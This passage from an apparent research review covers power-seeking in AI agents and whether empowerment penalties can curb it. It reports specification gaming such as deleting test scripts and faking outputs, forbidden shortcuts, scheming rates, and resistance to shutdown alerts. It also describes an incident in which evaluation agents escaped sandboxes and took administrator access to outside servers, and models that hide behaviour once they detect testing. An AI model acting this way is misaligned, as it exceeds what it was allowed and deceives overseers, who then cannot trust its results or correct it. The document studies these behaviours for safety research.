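*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put agents in charge of a sandboxed Linux machine. Each agent worked through ten tasks, such as configuring a login service or creating a user who could only read the logs, in one long conversation. It had up to 25 turns per task and saw the results of automated tests as it went. Every task had an ordinary solution, so an agent that gave itself permanent administrator rights would be taking power it didn't need for the task.

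A language model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked for five kinds of power-seeking:

- **Self-preservation**, such as resisting shutdown.
- **Increased autonomy**, such as taking unnecessary privileges.
- **Resource acquisition**, such as hoarding computing power or collecting unneeded data.
- **Environment modification**, such as making unauthorised changes or stretching the task to justify more access.
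- **Strategic concealment**, such as deleting logs.

Azarm and colleagues tested seven models under four conditions. They varied whether they warned the agent that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and whether they told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Each model did 400 tasks, for a total of 2,800.

The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Two researchers read all 51 and confirmed 40 as power-seeking. They also read 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge hadn't flagged, followed by some more, and agreed with the judge every time. The corrected rate is

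$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of tasks the judge flagged, $q_0$ is the share of harmless tasks it correctly passed, and $q_1$ is the share of power-seeking tasks it caught. With $q_0 = 0.996$ and $q_1 = 1$, a raw rate of 6% becomes about 5.6%. The table gives the corrected rates, along with average scores (from 0 to 1) for two other failures that Azarm and colleagues tracked separately.

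| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Specification gaming | Resistance to goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0.005 | 0 |

The correction's weakest assumption is $q_1 = 1$, meaning that the judge missed no cases in the 2,749 tasks it didn't flag. A check of 51 of these tasks found no misses, but the miss rate across all 2,749 could still be as high as 5.7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 157 more cases, and the overall rate would be 7% instead of 1.4%. The extra tasks the researchers read should narrow this range.

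As a check, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its role and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can detect open power-seeking, but subtle cases are harder. This 100% rate counts whole runs, whereas the main results count tasks. The average overall power-seeking score in the check was only 0.093, which would fit about one flagged task in each ten-task run.

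Azarm and colleagues also tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice. If the shop's staff always logged in as administrator, the judge might not flag an agent that did the same to correct a price.

However, the highest rate in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, probably overstates power-seeking. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions, guessing what they involved. In one run it installed two programs and wrote a script for a data pipeline that nobody had requested. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this behaviour to hallucination. Such behaviour goes beyond the assigned task, but it doesn't obviously give the agent more power. The average rate for the other six models is about 0.7%.

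Specification gaming, which means passing the tests without doing the job, was more common in the GPT models. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after failing for 15 turns to configure a server, and GPT-5-mini wrote a fake program that produced the output a test expected. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record partly because it gave up early, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

Some models also refused a security alert that told them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it because they arrived as ordinary user messages, even though they contained the correct code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for better proof of authority. If refusing such an alert counted as resisting termination, Opus's rate would be far above 1%. But an agent that doubts who sent an order isn't necessarily trying to keep its power,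 and stopping for anyone who knows the code would itself be a security risk.

### When the permitted route is blocked

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven tasks in which a program can check afterwards whether the agent took a particular shortcut, so most of their results do not rely on a judge. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The official route is to scale the service down and request more money, and the shortcut is to move credits from another team without approval. Across the seven tasks and ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

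When the official route worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took the shortcut in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical did not change the rate. In two conditions where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 percentage points. Agents seem to have taken the shortcut mainly because it worked, and they usually tried the official route first, as in 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the transcripts supported.

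If the forbidden shortcut is the only way to finish the task, the task in a sense needs the extra power. Runs that take it break the owner's rules, but they aren't clearly power-seeking by the earlier definition. An empowerment penalty can miss this kind of rule-breaking too, as with the editor account that couldn't issue refunds.

Changing the instructions reduced shortcuts without any training. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. Agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 with either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report that the task was blocked. These samples are small, but an experiment on an empowerment penalty should include this kind of comparison, since adding a sentence to the prompt costs much less than another training run.

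Instructions can also raise the rates. *SchemeArena* (2026) gave agents an explicit long-term goal and measured how often they schemed, or pursued a goal covertly. The rates ranged from 74% for o1 to 81% for Qwen3-8B. These are older models in a stress test, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would scheme during a routine task such as correcting a price.

### Does reinforcement learning make it more common?

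*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this question, InstrumentalEval, with 76 written scenarios about shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. The model only describes what it would do. Some scenarios practically invite a bad answer. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asks about any steps that people might not notice. As with the stories in MACHIAVELLI, a model that goes along with these scenarios may not behave the same way in ordinary work.

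In the newest study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the benchmark on 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The model was trained first to imitate example answers, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

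The judge labelled 25.0% of responses as instrumental after the first stage and 38.2% after the second. The share reached 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% by the end. For a larger model from the same family, the share was 35.5% after the first stage and 22.4% at the end.

The evidence is stronger for the final fall than for the early rise. Between the first stage and the final model, 13 scenarios lost the label and 3 gained it (two-sided $p$ of about 0.02). The rise from 38.2% to 46.1% is only six scenarios, and several versions in between scored below 38.2%. Preference training had produced most of the increase before reinforcement learning began. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% for the final model.

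Response length could explain part of the fall. Alparslan and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens. If reinforcement learning made the model reason for longer, more of its responses would have hit the limit before reaching a plan.

The wording of the prompt matters more than any of these training stages. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short ending to each InstrumentalEval prompt. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time when the ending stressed finishing the job without interruption, and 2.8% of the time when it demanded transparency and compliance. The version built for long reasoning gave them less often with the first ending (73.2%) and slightly more often with the second (4.2%), so the comparison doesn't show that more reasoning training makes instrumental answers more common.

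None of these models was trained on tasks where gaining access helps. Alparslan and colleagues point out that training on checked maths answers gives a model little reason to acquire credentials. An agent rewarded for fixing shop listings could learn that administrator accounts are useful, regardless of the results for OLMo.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left their sandboxes and reached the internet. They then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to several clusters, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. By 19 July they also had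 full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI never intended to release it, and it ran with fewer safeguards than a public product. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

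Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the specified weakness. They soon found another way to produce the correct proof, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that their reasoning about the scorer led many of them to continue. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents had obtained the proof, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

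METR's judgement about motive is probably the best available, but its investigators delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The incident counts as power-seeking even if the agents did not want power for its own sake. Each task concerned one piece of software, and administrator access to another company's servers went far beyond what it needed. The agents were assigned to exploit the software, and learning about the scorer was not part of that assignment, even if they thought they needed the access to pass, much like agents whose official route is blocked. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group, while others recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join.

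*SysAdmin* might have classified much of this as specification gaming. Its judge assigns each behaviour to only one category. When GPT-5.2 set up a fake copy of a website on its own machine to pass a test, the judge gave it the maximum score for specification gaming and zero for all five kinds of power-seeking. The low power-seeking rates in *SysAdmin* may therefore leave out behaviour like that in the incident.

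METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them, which is within the range of the benchmark results. The agents did much more damage because they shared what they found, so a rate measured on isolated agents can badly underestimate the risk from many agents running together.

Blocked tasks mattered here too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software from its public product. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. This training addresses blocked tasks directly, without measuring power.

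OpenAI reports that during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and that training reinforced this behaviour. Given this and the OLMo result, reinforcement learning may reduce power-seeking in one setting and increase it in another, depending on what earns reward.

An empowerment penalty would have been hard to apply in ExploitGym, because it would have penalised agents for taking control of the target software, as the task requires, as well as for taking control over Hugging Face. It would also miss some of the power that agents gained through each other. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and EELMA largely leaves out this kind of influence.

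### Training on rare behaviour

Suppose a quarter of the shop's tasks need the administrator account, and the agent also logs in needlessly in 4 of every 100 runs. Then, in every 100 runs, 25 use 6 bits each because the task requires it, 4 use 6 bits each unnecessarily, and 71 use 2 bits each. The penalty applies to all 316 bits, but only 16 are unnecessary, so about 95% of the penalty falls on ordinary, competent work.

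GRPO would cancel some of this by subtracting the average reward for each task. But if each of ten runs has a 4% chance of a needless login, there is about a 66% chance ($0.96^{10}$) that none of them contains one. If those ten runs also all succeed, GRPO only amplifies estimator errors and ordinary variation in how the agent worked.

A needless login gets a strong training signal when it appears. If one run in a group of ten logs in needlessly and all ten succeed, that run's advantage is $-3$ and each of the others gets about $+0.33$. But as the penalty makes needless logins rarer, fewer groups provide this signal. At a rate of 2%, about 82% of groups contain no needless login.

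Rare behaviour also makes it hard to tell whether the penalty has worked at all. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall from 4% to 2%, with an 80% chance of success and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent runs needed from each agent, one trained with the penalty and one without, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.04(0.96) + 0.02(0.98)\big]}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2} \approx 1{,}140.$$

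The developer would then expect about 46 power-seeking runs from one agent and 23 from the other. With 400 tasks each, as in *SysAdmin*, the developer would expect 16 and 8, and would have only about a 38% chance of detecting the difference. Tasks in the same conversation also aren't independent. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the developer would need 1.9 times as many tasks when running them in sessions of ten, or about 2,160 per agent. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, which is closer to the rates of most models in *SysAdmin*, would take about 4,700 tasks per agent even with independent runs.

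In Azarm and colleagues' tests, the judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks (2%) in the baseline condition and 7 of 700 (1%) when the agent faced only the termination threat. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time, so a halving at such low rates can be weak evidence of a real difference.

A developer could use fewer runs by testing where the behaviour is common. In *Instrumental Choices*, detecting a halving of the 17.6% rate in the blocked condition would take about 230 runs per agent, compared with about 2,400 for a halving of the ordinary 1.9% rate. However, the result would mostly concern forbidden shortcuts and might not apply to needless logins.

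These figures also compare only two trained agents. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different agents from the same settings, because the result depends on which runs happen to succeed early. To attribute a fall to the penalty, the developer would have to repeat the training several times with and without it and test every resulting agent.

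## What language models learn when training targets a measured signal

If an agent logs in as administrator less often after training with an empowerment penalty, the lower rate doesn't show whether the agent has become less inclined to take access it doesn't need or has found ways to lower the empowerment estimate while keeping just as much power. No published experiment separates the two. The closest experiments train language models on other signals, such as a record of broken rules, a game score or a judge's preferences. Their results suggest that a penalty can teach real restraint, but that this depends heavily on how well the signal matches what the developer wants.

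### Penalising broken rules

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model agent, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where breaking a stated limit earned more reward than any permitted approach. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs both on its own machine and by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions cap the number of requests, but the service keeps answering after the agent passes the cap. The reward measures how much work gets done.

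Shen trained one agent on this reward alone. For another, Shen subtracted a penalty $\lambda = 1$ from the reward of any run in which the agent had broken a rule. If $V_s$ is the highest reward available to an agent that breaks the rules and $V_c$ the highest available to one that follows them, following them is the better policy when

$$\lambda > V_s - V_c.$$

The thresholds for the administrator login came from the same comparison. Over 48 attempts in each condition, the results were:

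| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit at some point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished the task without breaking it | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done with requests capped | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with extra requests allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

On one job, the penalised agent made 9 requests to the outside service under the cap and 17 when the instructions allowed more, so it hadn't just learned to avoid the service. The extra requests raised its work score from 0.708 to 1.000, and it broke no rules either time.

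An empowerment penalty couldn't have taught the agent to distinguish allowed requests from forbidden ones. The service answers the same requests in both versions of the job, so the agent's potential empowerment is the same and only its permission differs. The eight extra requests add about 0.29 to the work done. Suppose the reward is the work done minus an empowerment penalty. If the penalty for making those requests exceeded 0.29, the best policy would skip them even when they were allowed, and if it were smaller, the best policy would make them even when they were forbidden.

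The penalty's effect also extended to tasks the agent hadn't seen. On 32 tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed while the agent was working, the penalised agent finished 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone. In another test, Shen trained agents only on software repair and then had them allocate resources. The penalty reduced the share of attempts with a violation that benefited the agent from 45.2% to 27.4%. Some of these differences may reflect damage from training on task reward alone, which made rule-breaking more common on the original tasks. The results are still good evidence that a penalty can teach more than avoiding one particular action.

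The penalty worked less well when Shen added it after the agent had already learned from task reward to break the rules. Further training with the penalty then only partly undid the habit. Even when violations increased the reward on only a quarter of the training tasks, the agent trained on task reward reached a violation rate of 97.9% on the request task after 128 updates. A shop agent could therefore learn to log in as administrator even if the login helped with only a minority of its jobs.

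These results come from one small model, and making too many requests is a mild form of power-seeking because it gives the agent no lasting control. More importantly, Shen's penalty relied on exact checks of what the agent had done, whereas an empowerment estimate misses some kinds of power and counts some harmless behaviour as power.

### When the score and the goal differ

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied what happens when a score leaves out part of the goal. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, into text. In some of these games, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt included the grid and the available actions, but not the goal.

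In one game, the agent can take a shortcut across a square. Crossing it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but lowers the hidden score every time. During training, the largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, with no such gap between them. Since 40 is roughly the maximum, the largest model seems to have avoided the square when the supervisor was there and crossed it otherwise. An agent trained with an empowerment penalty could similarly learn to avoid only the kinds of access that the empowerment estimator detects.

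Another game, Boat Race, gives points for stepping onto arrow tiles, which are meant to lead the agent around a track. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned about 22 points and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50 points, so the models did poorly even by the visible reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, because the models were competent enough to find a decent strategy immediately and GRPO reinforced it before they had tried anything better.

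Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard remedies without success. They gave the smaller models credit for individual steps, encouraged them to explore, and let them see more of their own history. They also rewarded less predictable output, but a small reward changed nothing and a larger one made the output incoherent.

The shop agent could get stuck in much the same way. If it already logs in on most runs, it can lower its effective empowerment by logging in on all of them. Working from the editor account would also lower the penalty, but the agent would have to try it often enough for training to reinforce it. Logging in on every run wouldn't lower a penalty on potential empowerment, but the agent would still have to try the editor account before training could reinforce its use.

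The problem looks somewhat worse in the gridworlds than it would be in the shop, where the owner can tell the agent which account to use. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger, untrained model that the aim of Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Training also worked well in a game where the visible reward matched the goal. But the models in Shen's experiment had clear instructions throughout and still learned to break the limits when trained on task reward.

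An agent's failure to explore can also protect it from learning harmful behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned harmful ways to earn reward in one environment, while safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces, so a model that rarely tries something harmful has little chance of being rewarded for it. But the direction of the effect depended on the environment, so developers can't rely on earlier safety training to keep an agent from learning to seek power.

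### Learning what the grader rewards

An agent might stay out of the administrator account because the owner hasn't allowed it in, or because it expects to lose reward for logging in. Both reasons produce the same behaviour in training, but only the first still gives the agent a reason to stay out if it later concludes that nobody is scoring its logins.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to tell such agents apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

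The method changes the model's beliefs and then measures what it does. Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers some feature, such as double quotation marks in code, while the developer prefers the alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $p$ of the first copy's answers and a share $q$ of the second copy's, the measure is the difference in log-odds,

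$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only preferences, not model behaviour, so the model can't copy an example from them.

They applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main tests.

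In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then got a task that it could finish only by using that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions was about 0.75 in log-odds for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version could evidently behave honestly, but whether it did depended largely on what it expected to score well.

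Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's choice between two ways of writing a list followed that preference. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference between the two copies rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the one trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

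It's unclear how much of this would apply to an empowerment penalty. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. A model may also find an estimate in bits harder to work out than a set of unit tests, since the page doesn't show how much a click changes the estimate. But even without knowing the formula, an agent that noticed that logins tend to lower its score could avoid them whenever it expected to be scored.

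Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training can teach models like this to satisfy the grader without changing what they would do unobserved. The evidence from an earlier project at the same organisations is mixed. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The models then took fewer covert actions, but they also noticed more often that they were being tested. According to Højmark and colleagues, the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

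When a model gets better at recognising tests, a fall in bad behaviour becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the shop agent logs in needlessly in 4% of runs before training. If it recognises three-quarters of tests, and training stops the needless logins only in those, the developer will measure a rate of 1% while the rate in real use stays at 4%. More generally, penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can teach a model to hide that behaviour.

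### How far the training spreads

A developer who penalises needless logins in a simulated shop presumably wants the agent to leave other people's accounts alone on other websites too. Narrow training can have broad effects, though the best-known examples are harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a later experiment in which training models on low-stakes examples of exploiting a reward made them misbehave in unrelated ways, even though the harmful examples had been removed.

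Anthropic reported a similar result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), where models that learned to exploit their reward became misaligned more broadly. These models learned by reinforcement learning instead of from written examples, so their training was closer to the shop agent's. Later safety training removed the misbehaviour in some contexts but not in others.

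Dubiński, Betley and colleagues examined how such problems can survive an attempted fix in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked it to format its answer as Python text, which resembles the insecure-code examples.

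They also tried training on the insecure code first and on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards. This removed most of the problem, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times as often as without it. That rate is low, and these experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. But like Shen's attempt to undo rule-breaking, they support the conclusion that an empowerment penalty will probably work better from the start of agent training than after the agent has learned to log in. A developer who adds the penalty late should test the agent on tasks that resemble the ones where it learned the habit.

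Developers can also try to stop bad behaviour from spreading by telling the model during training that the behaviour is acceptable there. Anthropic found that this method, called inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the broader misalignment. A developer using an empowerment bonus for exploration could similarly tell the agent that it may take any access it finds in the sandbox.

But that instruction could later act as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for them. The model then gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions when the original prompt was present, but showed no misalignment with differently worded prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried a related method at an earlier stage of training, using text that described unsafe AI behaviour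 only within a specially marked context. The resulting models were more aligned outside that context, which suggests developers have some control over where a behaviour appears.

### Reinforcing access along with good work

An agent can learn to acquire resources without being rewarded for it if the runs in which it does so are better in other ways. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this with preference training. They built models that answered certain prompts either accurately and safely but with a planted bias, or poorly but without the bias. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality, and a reward model learned from the rankings.

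One of the nine main biases was asking the user for more information, data or resources. In 43.4% of the comparisons, only the preferred answer had this bias, compared with 1.5% where only the rejected answer did. The reward model therefore learned to favour these requests as well as answer quality. When Hahm and colleagues generated up to 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, requests for resources became more common as the number of answers grew.

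The shop could produce the same effect. If one run in ten logs in as administrator and those runs always get the best ratings, choosing the best of eight runs selects one with a login 57% of the time ($1 - 0.9^8$), even if the rater doesn't care about the login. Hahm and colleagues found that reward models that didn't favour the bias itself still strengthened it, because the biased answers were better and so scored higher. When the biased answers were only slightly better, the bias rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. It didn't grow when the two kinds of answer were equally good.

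These models had an artificially strong link between bias and quality, and asking a user for more information is often reasonable. Hahm and colleagues didn't train a model on the resource bias with reinforcement learning, but they did so for a simpler bias, frequent use of the word "AI". PPO raised that bias from 19.4% of answers to all of them. They leave open whether a link between bias and quality arises in ordinary training. It seems quite likely to arise for agents, since more access often makes a job easier.

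An empowerment penalty could counteract this link by giving lower scores to runs with more access. But it would also favour anything else that lowers the empowerment estimate. If short, repetitive runs tend to have low estimates, training will reinforce brevity and repetition along with restraint.

### Consequences for the three proposals

Penalising an agent's own empowerment would most likely reduce its power-seeking, but unevenly. Shen's results give good reason to expect some restraint on new tasks if the developer keeps the task reward, states the limits in the instructions and applies the penalty from the start. The results support penalising potential empowerment more than effective empowerment, because an agent can avoid a penalty on effective empowerment by becoming predictable, much as the Boat Race models settled into a loop. They don't show that the agent would show restraint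 when it believed no penalty applied.

Some of the same problems could make a bonus on the agent's own empowerment less dangerous. An agent that seeks access only because it expects a reward might stop once nobody is scoring it. An agent might also learn to produce varied error messages instead of gaining real control. But a developer shouldn't count on this, because a bonus that works as intended teaches the agent to gain power. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this habit could spread well beyond the training environment, and Shen's result with a minority of profitable violations suggests that the agent could learn it quickly.

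A reward for human empowerment could teach the agent to seek power as a side effect. Suppose the agent logs in as administrator in three of ten runs, and those runs leave the owner with 3 bits of empowerment, while the other seven leave the owner with 2 bits. The average is 2.3, so before any division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives every action in the login runs a weight of $+0.7$ and every action in the others $-0.3$. The login becomes more likely, even if a different action in those runs raised the owner's empowerment. This is the intended result if the agent needed administrator access to repair the owner's controls. Otherwise, training has reinforced a needless login, even though the reward doesn't measure the agent's own power.

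The agent could also learn to give the owner useless options that raise the estimate, such as a thousand ways to label an order. The coding assistant trained with Empower had less opportunity to do this because it learned from selected text instead of a reward. The same method would be harder to apply to a shop agent, since someone would first need recordings that show when a helpful agent acts and when it leaves the choice to the owner.
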